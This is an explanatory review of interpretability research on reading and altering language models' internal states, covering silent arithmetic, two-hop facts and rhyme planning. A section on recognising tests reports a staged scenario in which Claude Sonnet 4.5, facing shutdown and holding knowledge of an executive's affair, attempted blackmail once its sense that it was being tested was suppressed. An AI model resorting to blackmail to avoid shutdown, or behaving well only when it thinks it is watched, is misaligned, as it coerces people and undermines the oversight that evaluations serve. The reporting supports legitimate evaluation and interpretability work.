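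In July 2026, researchers tested whether NLAs for three open-weight models could reveal silent arithmetic. They gave the models about 900 competition maths problems, told them to answer immediately, and read the NLA's description of the activation just before the answer. Gemma 3 27B got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. In those 45 cases, the descriptions mentioned the correct answer 84% of the time but singled it out only 42% of the time, and 16% of them even loosely resembled a chain of reasoning. When Gemma was wrong, the description never singled out the answer Gemma was about to give. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, and those for Qwen2.5 7B were much worse.

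One of the best descriptions, for a problem about the slope of a line, gave the formula, an intermediate value and the answer. But a verbaliser is itself a language model, so if it can tell from the activation what the problem is, it can write a plausible solution without any record of how the other model solved it. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by the school method was plausible for the same reason.

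The researchers tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the text of the problems alone. One invented description was usually worse than the real one for reconstructing the activation, but the best of ten was about as good. They also tried a related tool that answers questions about activations. Given the activations from the problem text, it wrote convincing solutions that reached the correct answer, apparently just as often when the model had got the problem badly wrong. In those cases, the tool can't have been reporting the reasoning behind the model's answer.

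The test doesn't rule out that NLAs can find silent steps. These small models may have done little silent reasoning on such problems, and the activations came from about two thirds of the way through the layers, where a model may not yet have reached an answer. NLAs are also still changing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims and improved results by using several layers and positions at once. Their tests include detecting whether a hint misled a model. They also found that training for too long worsened performance on some tests.

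When an NLA and the J-lens disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. According to the NLA, the model had represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those earlier positions. The NLA may have invented the detail, or the J-lens, which the researchers read at only one layer, may have missed it.

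### Recognising a test without saying so

Developers use staged scenarios to test whether a model will misbehave. If the model detects that a scenario is staged, it may behave well for that reason, so developers want to know what it has detected even when its output doesn't mention it.

In one such scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. As the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail", as well as "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" from the activations, and compared 180 responses with and without this change. The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number that attempted blackmail rose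 from 0 to 13 (7%).

In most of the unaltered responses, the model stated that it had recognised the test, but 29% never mentioned it. All responses to a given prompt start from the same activations, so "fake" and "fictional" were also present before the responses that didn't mention the test. The presence of those words alone does not show that the recognition affected those responses.

Nanda objects that removing these directions may only stop the model from writing words such as "fake". A model reads its own words as it goes on, so one that writes "this is clearly a test" will probably continue differently from one that cannot. The rise in blackmail might therefore come from a change in the written reasoning, without any change in what the model had silently recognised.

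Nanda still expects that some of the effect is real, because the model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 unaltered responses that didn't mention a test. A rough calculation supports this. With the directions removed, about 175 of 180 responses didn't mention a test, and 13 of the 180 attempted blackmail. If not mentioning a test were all that mattered, we would expect about four attempts among the 52, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. But the responses came from only six prompts, and a model that happens not to mention a test may differ from one that can't. A more direct check would be to ban the same words from the output without changing the activations, and see whether blackmail rises as much.

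Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-lens agreed with NLAs. They used the J-lens to score each activation by how strongly it pointed to "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. An NLA-based method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in test conversations with Opus 4.6 as showing that the model recognized a test without saying so. Given one flagged and one unflagged position, the J-lens scored the flagged one higher about 85% of the time.

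The agreement is good, but the J-lens would still not be a reliable alarm, because the NLA flags so few positions. At this level of agreement, a threshold might catch roughly 60% of the flagged positions and 10% of the others. It would then raise about 9,500 alarms, only about 120 of them at positions the NLA flagged.

The two methods could also agree and both be wrong, since nobody knows for certain at which positions the model recognized a test. Both might respond to text that looks artificial, whether or not the model has concluded that it is being tested. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the J-lens score fell on all 11 sets of prompts, but this could be because the model recognized a test less often or because the text looked less artificial. Ordinary conversations can also score high, and six of the 16 evaluations the researchers examined scored no higher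 on average than real conversations on Claude.ai.

Nanda doubts that NLAs reliably measure this recognition, and points out that both methods depend on how the model represents words, so we should expect some agreement between them. If the J-lens signalled recognition during a test and the model didn't mention it, Nanda would become moderately more confident that the model had recognised the test.

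## Does changing an internal step show that the model used it?

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the J-lens to carrying in addition, notes that a J-lens readout is not evidence that a model used the words it lists. To test for use, researchers change an internal step and leave the prompt alone. If the model used that step, its answer should change to match.

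### From spider to ant

Gurnee and colleagues published the main tests of this kind in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their swap works on two J-lens directions at a time. It measures how strongly an activation points along each one and exchanges the two strengths:

h_new = h + (c_ant − c_spider) · v_spider + (c_spider − c_ant) · v_ant

Here *h* is the activation, the *v*'s are the directions for the two words, and the *c*'s are their strengths. If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" a strength of 0.2, the swap removes 2.8 units of "spider" and adds 2.8 units of "ant". The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever represents legs or the sentence's grammar. The researchers make this swap at every token position across a range of layers, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

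After the swap, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". The prompt still mentioned webs, so a model that went straight from webs to eight legs should still have answered "8". A swap that only damaged the computation might also have changed the answer, but it would have been unlikely to produce the number of legs on an ant. The result also can't be explained by J-lens directions being good at making a model say particular words, because the "ant" direction makes a model more likely to say "ant", and this model said "6".

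Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 two-hop questions, swapping the middle fact in each for a random alternative of the same kind. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's most likely answer became the one implied by the new fact. The swap succeeded on 54% of the questions in Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 questions, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

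They also checked whether the effect depended on using the J-lens to find the middle fact. For 90 two-hop prompts, they built a probe for each middle fact without the lens and split it into the part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce, called the J-space part, and the remainder. The J-space part contained only about 10–15% of the probe's variation. Swapping it alone produced the new answer on 61% of prompts, about as often as swapping the J-lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder did so on 28%.

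Most of that 28% still depended on J-space, because a later layer can take a concept from the remainder and write it back into J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the concept's J-space strengths at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. So most of what a probe detects may have little effect on the answer.

### Was the answer already in the middle step?

The main alternative explanation is that the swap inserts the answer directly. The "spider" direction may overlap a little with the direction for "8", and the "ant" direction with the one for "6". Swapping the animals would then also partly swap the numbers, and the model could give the new answer without looking up how many legs an ant has.

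Nanda describes a more elaborate version, using a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a direction for "is a capital city". A model could work out in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital, and add the two directions. Swapping the direction for "France" for another country's would change the answer, even though the model would not have first found the country and then looked up its capital.

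To test whether swapping the middle fact worked only because it contained some of the answer, Gurnee and colleagues compared the effects of swapping the middle fact and swapping the answer at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. They reasoned that, if so, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Among the successful trials, the middle-fact swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda finds this persuasive, because swapping the middle fact was also much more effective than swapping the answer in the layers where one would expect the model to have found the middle fact but not the answer.

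This control is imperfect because a swap only exchanges the strengths already present. Before the model has formed "8", exchanging "8" for "6" changes almost nothing, but exchanging a strong "spider" for "ant" at the same depth could still add a little "6". The "spider" swap might therefore appear to work earlier only because it adds some of the answer directly. A fairer control would be to add a fixed amount of "6" at each depth and see when that starts to work. The 17% lead is a median, so the lead was smaller than that in half of the trials.

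The arithmetic results are harder to explain away. Gurnee and colleagues checked the order in which 21, 42 and 49 had appeared when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, using a method that does not depend on the lens. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, did the same for prompts in which it was some other number, and added the difference at a single layer. Adding it about 71% of the way through the network changed the answer, but adding it much earlier or later did not. Changing 42 worked at about 79%, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Changing 21 had no effect at depths where changing 49 still did, as we would expect if the model had already used the 21.

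In Sonnet 4.5, they then put the same number in two different places:

| Swap | Answer it favoured | Calculation implied |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 → 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

If the direction for 63 contained a ready-made answer, it should have pushed the model towards the same answer both times. Instead, the effect depended on which step the 63 replaced, so the later layers must have calculated with it. This is only one calculation, but it is better evidence against a ready-made answer than the timing is.

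A test involving choices supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed a model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging the directions for these words reversed the model's choice in both versions. The direction for "switch" probably doesn't contain the letter B, since switching leads to B only if the previous choice was A.

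### A replication that came out differently

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of these tests on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen is less capable than the Claude models, so they had to write new questions that it could answer without written steps. Swapping the middle fact in two-hop questions had a weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better throughout. The arithmetic test failed altogether.

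Nanda attributes the two-hop result to the questions being too easy. Many involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related by simple addition, as in the champagne example. On some of the prompts Nanda looked at, swapping the country worked about as well as swapping the capital, which fits this explanation.

This is a reasonable explanation, but Nanda arrived at it after seeing the results. Testing it would require two-hop questions that Qwen can answer but whose middle facts and answers aren't related in this way. Until someone does that, the Qwen results fit a smuggled answer at least as well as they fit two separate steps. The Qwen results don't refute the Claude results, since a larger model may do in sequence what a smaller one does by association. But they mean that the best evidence comes from one company's models, tested by its own researchers. Li and colleagues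 had redirected two-hop answers in a similar way using the logit lens before the J-lens existed, so the general idea doesn't rest on these experiments alone.

### Interventions that create what they find

Changing an activation can also make a model do something it would not otherwise have done. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead researchers who use activation patching. These researchers run a model on one prompt but replace some of its activations with those from another prompt. They might run "The Colosseum is in" with some activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then says "Paris", the copied activations seem to contain the landmark's location.

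Changing an internal step can mislead when the researcher replaces only one direction within an activation. For example, suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is 2 for the Eiffel Tower and −2 for the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. The second can make the model output "Paris", but it is 0 for both prompts. Replacing the whole Colosseum activation with the Eiffel Tower one changes (−2, 0) to (2, 0), and the output stays the same.

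Suppose the researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal, where both numbers rise together. That part is (−1, −1) for the Colosseum and (1, 1) for the Eiffel Tower. Subtracting the first and adding the second changes the Colosseum activation from (−2, 0) to (0, 2). The second number is now 2, a value it had on neither prompt, and the model outputs "Paris". The patch has only activated a pathway that the model was not using, but the researcher would wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction stores the location.

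Makelov and colleagues saw this happen in a task where a model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They searched for a direction that would change the model's answer, and found one in a part of the network that earlier research had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task. A similar effect may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a model by changing a part that does not store it.

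In the same task, they also found a direction that the model did use, and confirmed this by tracing how other parts of the network wrote and read it, so they do not conclude that patching single directions is worthless. They argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. The spider swap takes place there. Gurnee and colleagues also calculated the J-lens directions in advance from ordinary text, instead of searching for whatever would turn an "8" into a "6". Both facts make it less likely that the swap activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use, though they don't rule it out.

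A more basic problem affects claims that a model follows a whole algorithm, such as "find the animal, then look up its legs". To test such a claim, researchers look for a mapping from the model's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable through the mapping and check whether the model's output changes as it would in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then any network can be fitted to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One of these is that different inputs always produce different activations.

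If the activations still identify the input exactly, a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute every step of the algorithm itself, much as a probe can add 4 and 17. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random, untrained parameters. The models cannot do the task, but the mappings passed the intervention test 100% of the time.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions (weighted sums) avoids this result, and the spider swap is linear. But the restriction is safe only if models store information in a linear form, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't, so researchers who use it may miss real steps. If they allow any mapping, they can find steps that aren't there, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled point in between. They found that simpler mappings were enough to pass the test as training went on, so the complexity of the mapping required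 may be informative even when passing the test is not.

### What a successful swap proves

A swap shows that the later layers can compute the answer from the internal step if it produces the specific answer that the new step implies, and if it is unlikely to have inserted the answer itself or activated a normally dormant pathway. In the spider example, part of the network computes the number of legs from the animal represented in the activations, even when the prompt describes a different animal.

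This doesn't quite show that the model needed "spider" to answer "8" in the first place. A model might have both a direct route from webs to eight and a route through the animal, and a strong "ant" might override the direct route. To rule this out, researchers have to remove the step without putting anything in its place. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for the words the model was about to say. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop questions dropped to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice factual questions hardly changed. The two-hop answers therefore depended on something in J-space, but this test removes far more than the direction for one animal. They also removed the direction for the middle fact alone and found a substantial effect, but they measured the overall change in the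 model's predictions, not how often it stopped answering correctly.

A swap also doesn't show how the model arrived at "spider", whether it put the step into words, or what it does on questions where nobody tried a swap.

### What a failed swap does not prove

Swaps often fail, but a failed swap doesn't show that the model took a shortcut on that question. In the arithmetic example, swapping the direction for 17 or for 4 had essentially no effect on the answer to (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. Yet the model must have used both numbers, because it got the sum right. It presumably represented them in a form that the J-lens directions for "17" and "4" don't match.

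Results also vary greatly with the kind of concept. Gurnee and colleagues made 192 swaps in prompts that asked for different facts about the same thing, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Of the 48 swaps between countries, 42 succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. Success was closely related to how strongly the original concept appeared in the activations before the swap, since a weak concept gives a swap little to exchange. Doubling the strength of the swap raised total successes from 76 to 101.

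Nanda points out that each J-lens direction only approximates the one the model uses, so removing it removes only part of the concept. Increasing the strength of the intervention removes more of the concept, but it also adds more of the approximation error, which can disrupt the rest of the computation.

Some swaps fail because the concept has no single-token name. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". The J-lens has a direction only for the fragment "tch", and swapping that direction does not change the answer. When the researchers built a direction for the whole name "Tchaikovsky" and swapped it for "Beethoven", the answer became "German". This shows that the model had been using the composer's identity, which the first swap missed.

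Backup parts of a model can hide a real cause even when the researcher has found the right direction. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, disabled one part of a large language model and found that later parts, normally inactive, took over its role. The output barely changed, so the disabled part looked unimportant, although the model had been relying on it until then. A failed intervention therefore doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the part, just as a score of zero on an insensitive awareness test doesn't prove that a person was unaware.

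### Can patching show that written reasoning was bypassed?

Some researchers use patching to ask whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran small models on the same question with and without reasoning in the prompt. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. For comparison, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen other tokens. Apart from adjustments for very small numbers, their index is

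index = max(0, D_reasoning − D_control) / (D_reasoning + D_control)

where each *D* is a fall in log-probability. If the falls are 0.9 and 0.1, the index is 0.8, and the answer depended mainly on the reasoning tokens. They call an index near zero a bypass.

On 20 questions that require several facts, the average index across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4 is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning but was not specially trained to reason. On 20 school maths problems, the index for DialoGPT-large ranged from zero on five problems to 0.87 on another. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models can produce plausible reasoning but reach their answers in another way.

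Their experiments don't support that conclusion, because the models had not written the reasoning. For the questions requiring several facts, the reasoning came from the dataset, which supplies relevant facts and a breakdown of each question. In another test, on common misconceptions, the index was close to zero almost everywhere, but the "reasoning" was only the instruction "Let's think step by step", so the prompt contained no steps for the model to bypass.

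The index can also be low when an answer does depend on the reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge. A model might read the reasoning in an early layer and copy its conclusion to the position where it will write the answer. Replacing the activations at the reasoning tokens in a later layer would then have no effect on the answer. An average across all layers will also be low if the dependence shows up in only a few of them. And because the index subtracts the effect of the control, it is zero whenever the control does as much damage as replacing the reasoning activations, however much the answer depended on the reasoning.

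A better version would replace reasoning that the model had written itself, starting from the first layer, before the model could copy anything from it. If the model still gave the same answer, it probably did not need the text, though it might have remembered the answer instead of working it out silently.

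## How can silent planning be told from ordinary next-word prediction?

Interventions can also test whether a model plans. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it may choose the rhyme before starting the second line or find one only at the end, and the finished couplet can look the same either way. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the small open model Gemma-2-2B continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Both lines rhyme, but researchers who looked inside the models concluded that Claude had planned its rhyme, whereas *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports no sign of planning in Gemma.

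### A definition that a model can fail

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning silently only if it meets two conditions. The first is *forward planning*, in which the model represents a word or idea before it is due, and that representation causes the model to write it. The second is *backward planning*, in which the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word or idea.

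Being able to predict a later word from a model's activations is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the numbers to come, but the task needs no plan. Forward planning, in which the model represents a later word early and uses that representation to write it, is not enough either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so representing "Austin" early did not affect the words before it.

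The definition excludes two simpler explanations. The model may improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and choosing a rhyme only near the end. Or the information it uses to choose the current word may also happen to predict a later one.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names two ways a model's activations could come to contain information about later words. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with later words, even though it is useless for the current one. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the current word, and the same information also helps with later words.

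Researchers have tested for silent planning by changing how models learn. In ordinary training, an error on a later word adjusts every earlier computation that contributed to it, so a model can learn to prepare for later words. In *myopic* training, the researchers block those adjustments, and each position learns only from the error on its own next word. The *myopia gap* is the difference in error between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. The gap should be small if the computation that predicts the next word also provides enough information for later words, an explanation known as *breadcrumbs*.

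The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. A tiny model reads a list of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one. Occasionally, it must add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine. Even when only 1% of positions required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. So models can learn to pre-cache, or compute values in advance, even when those values are seldom needed.

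On ordinary text, the gap was small for models the size of GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation, but it was not negligible for the larger Pythia 2.8B. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) later found evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2. It trained a simple predictor to read words up to five places ahead from the model's activations, and the features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to the predictor's output than the others did.

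How far ahead a model holds information about its own output depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models writing text from an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models finding a path held information about much later ones.

Saying that a model pre-caches is still a weaker claim than saying that it plans. Nanda gives the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before either word is needed. The model has prepared for later words, but it hasn't chosen an ending or started writing towards one. We can also learn little about rhyming from average results on ordinary text, because rhyming is one of the few tasks where a writer knows in advance roughly what the last word must be.

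### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku just before it wrote its line about the rabbit. They found features (activation patterns that represent particular concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline token that ends the first line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

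The researchers also added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". They did this at one token at a time, and the final word changed only when they did it at the newline. They then added a "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their method missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

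A changed ending is good evidence of forward planning, but a change in the words before it is better. Adding "green" might only make the model more likely to write "green" when it reaches a suitable place, after a line it would have written anyway. But the model also replaced "like a starving", which suits "rabbit", with "a powerful", which suits "habit", so it had changed the earlier words to fit the new ending.

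Gurnee and colleagues found a similar effect with the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and a Claude model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light" inside the network, the word after "Prepared to face the" changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

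The change from "coming" to "morning" distinguishes planning from ordinary next-word prediction. "Light" and "fight" both rhyme with "night", so a model that picked its rhyme at the last moment could have ended with either one, but that would not explain the change to an earlier word. "Morning" does not rhyme with "night" and was not part of the swap. The model apparently wrote it because it goes well before "light".

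Putting "light" into the activations might make the model write about daybreak even if it has no plan for the end of the line, because "morning" and "light" are related in meaning. To rule this out, researchers need earlier words that depend on the planned word but are unrelated to its meaning.

### A or an

The choice between "a" and "an" is a good test for silent planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The model has to choose the article before it writes the noun, and "an" has no connection with accounting except that "accountant" begins with a vowel.

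The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In that model, the researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the model choose "an" less often. Making them five times stronger in cases a model had got wrong greatly increased correct uses of "an", even in the 4B and 8B models.

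They also considered whether the "accountant" feature might simply resemble the model's output direction for "an". When they strengthened the planning features but held all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through those other features. The model also doesn't seem to treat "an accountant" as one long word, because it chose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left".

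These models therefore meet both conditions, though the plan reaches only one or two words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might develop slowly because the model always sees the real text during ordinary training, so if it fails to predict "an", the text supplies the word anyway. Training a model on its own output may create more pressure to plan, because it has to continue from its own mistakes.

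### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Nanda's team failed to reproduce the poetry result on Qwen 3.6 27B, though Nanda still finds the original result compelling. As with arithmetic, the cause may be a mistake in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen plans a sound instead of a word. Hanna and Ameisen found that the older Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme through separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. If Qwen 3.6 had planned only the sound "-ight", there would be no planned "fight" to swap for "light".

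Nanda is also an author of the most positive study of open models, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight" rhymes, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

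To test whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. With the first line gone, only the wording of the second could suggest the rhyme. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. This could partly reflect a shared topic, since a first line about night may lead to a second line about darkness, which invites "light" without any plan. But a shared topic doesn't easily explain why, after an intervention that left the first line unchanged, the altered second lines led to their new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to theirs.

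Hanna and Ameisen got a different result for couplets. They strengthened the features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line, and the larger Qwen-3 models then produced that rhyme about 40% of the time, while their normal rhyming rate is about 60%. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so the altered line's wording had not made that rhyme more likely.

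This test may have missed a difference between the two lines, because a push strong enough to produce a rhyme in any line would hide it. Maar and colleagues' test avoids this problem but doesn't show how early the preparation begins. The attention heads (parts that copy information between positions) that carried the rhyme in Gemma2 9B mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in Qwen-3 that prepared short phrases such as "in the night". Both studies are therefore compatible with smaller models planning a few words ahead but not a whole line.

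A further problem with changing the activations at the last word of the first line is that this would also change the ending in a model that improvises, since such a model uses that word to choose a rhyme. The newline is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound of its own. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two places in 14 models. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the newline, on average eight tokens ahead. In ordinary text, similar probes were no better at that distance than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced all the activations at one position with those from a poem that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the new line took that rhyme.

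| Model | Change at the rhyme word | Change at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the newline. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also had it there but apparently didn't use it. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. The numbers come from only five pairs of poems, but Ma and Rui got the same pattern with a second method and more data. They counted only endings, which shows forward planning. Maar and colleagues provide evidence of the other part of planning in Gemma-3-27B, because their changes at the newline also altered the words leading up to the rhyme.

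A failed test for planning at the newline doesn't prove that a model improvises. Halfway through the line, it might go back to the earlier rhyme word, choose an ending, and write the last few words to fit.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for planning at the newline in four small models and did not find it. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" at the newline made "around" the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 lines, but the lines still ended with the poem's original rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out". A word before the rhyme changed only because the model wrote "around" immediately. So a change before the end of the line is evidence of a plan only if the new words lead up to the new ending.

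The features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced the newline's activations at every layer with those from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin describes the planning result as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted, and has no evidence about models as large as Claude.

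### Asking for the rhyme

A planned rhyme differs from the unsaid "spider" because the model eventually writes it, ending the line with "fight". The text doesn't show that the model had chosen "fight" before it wrote "coming". If the model had first written "I could rhyme night with fight" in its reasoning, it would have put the plan into words, so researchers need to check the reasoning as well as the poem.

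Asking the model afterwards whether it chose the rhyme first is a poor test, because it could just describe how poets usually work, much as Claude described the school method of addition.

A fairer test is to stop one copy of the model after "Prepared to face the", ask how the line will end, and compare its answer with the endings that uninterrupted copies write. But a model without a plan might work out an ending only when asked, and the words already written might make that ending easy to guess. A second model's guesses from the same unfinished couplets can serve as a baseline. If the first model names the ending correctly in 80 of 100 couplets and the second in 75, the first model's answers are little evidence that it is reporting its own plan.

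If the researcher stops the model at the newline, before the next line has any words, there is less text to guess the answer from. The researcher could also swap "fight" for "light" in the model's internal state before asking. If the answer changes from "fight" to "light" while the text stays the same, it must depend on something inside the model. But the swap might make the model say "light" whatever the question, so the researcher should also ask another copy with the same swap an unrelated question, such as which word ended the first line, and check that it still answers "night".

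Some of the J-lens experiments come close to this. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby", it named rugby. But they read the lens immediately before the answer, so the model may have chosen the sport only at that point. In another experiment, they inserted "lightning" while the model read a question about implanted thoughts. The model named the word when it reached the point of reporting the thought, not at the start of its reply. A model can therefore hold a word to report later, at least when the prompt tells it to look for one, but a model writing a couplet has no such instruction.

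They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the related concepts from its activations largely undid the improvement. This suggests that a model's answers when interrupted can draw on the same representations that guide its behavior without interruption, though the experiment did not involve plans for particular words.

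A correct answer to "How will this line end?" shows only that the model can name the ending. To test whether it can also report having chosen that word in advance, researchers would have to ask it directly, both for lines where an intervention had shown a plan and for lines where it had not. If the model answers yes equally often for both, it may be able to name the word without being able to report when it chose it.

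## Can report and use be separated inside a model?

We can test what a model can report by asking it how its line will end, and what it uses by looking at the words it then writes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared report and use for simpler facts, such as the language of a passage. They gave a model several tasks that depended on the same fact, altered the model's representation of that fact in the J-space, and checked which answers changed.

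The designs resemble human experiments partly because the psychologists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who ran the masked-digit experiments, commented on a draft and proposed some of the tests. They also developed the theory of consciousness that inspired the research, so they had a stake in how it turned out.

### Writing Spanish and saying "Spanish"

The Spanish prose that a model kept continuing in Spanish after a swap to "French" was one of eight passages in this experiment. For each passage, the model had four kinds of task:

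- name the language
- answer a question that depends on the language, such as how to say "hello" in it
- continue the passage
- say whether the passage changes language partway through

The J-lens listed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks. After the swap, the model's answers in the first two tasks matched the new language on essentially every trial. For the Spanish passage, "Hola" became "Bonjour" and the old currency changed from the peseta to the franc. The model's responses in the other two tasks hardly changed. When the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, the model still detected it after the swap.

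This simple dissociation is striking because the model wrote in the correct language while confidently naming a different one.

But the researchers made the swap at the question's tokens, so the passage's own tokens could still carry "Spanish". The model may use information from the question's tokens when it names the language, but it can use the last few Spanish words when it continues the passage. If so, the two tasks differ only in which positions they draw information from. Making the same swap at every position would better test whether writing Spanish depends on the J-space at all.

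The two tasks also may not need the same information. A model can continue Spanish prose by predicting which words follow other Spanish words, without using the fact that the language is Spanish, just as Reber's participants could sort strings without knowing the rules. Eight passages is also a small sample. Even if the continuation had never changed in any of them, the true rate of change could be as high as 31%.

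### A number that appears on request

The line-length experiment used eleven passages. The lens showed numbers when the model needed the line's length to answer a question, but not when it only had to break its lines in the right place. The researchers swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties, this time at every position. The model's reported length changed from "46" to "65", close to the 66 that the swap implied.

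They also asked for the first letter of the number. The model answered "F", for forty-six, and "S" after the swap. The lens showed numbers at even more positions than when the model had to state the length, although the model never wrote one. So the lens wasn't just picking up a number the model was about to say.

The same swap did not move the line breaks, but this adds little evidence, because a swap has almost nothing to exchange when the lens shows no numbers. Adding a strong "sixty-six" while the model continues the passage would be a fairer test.

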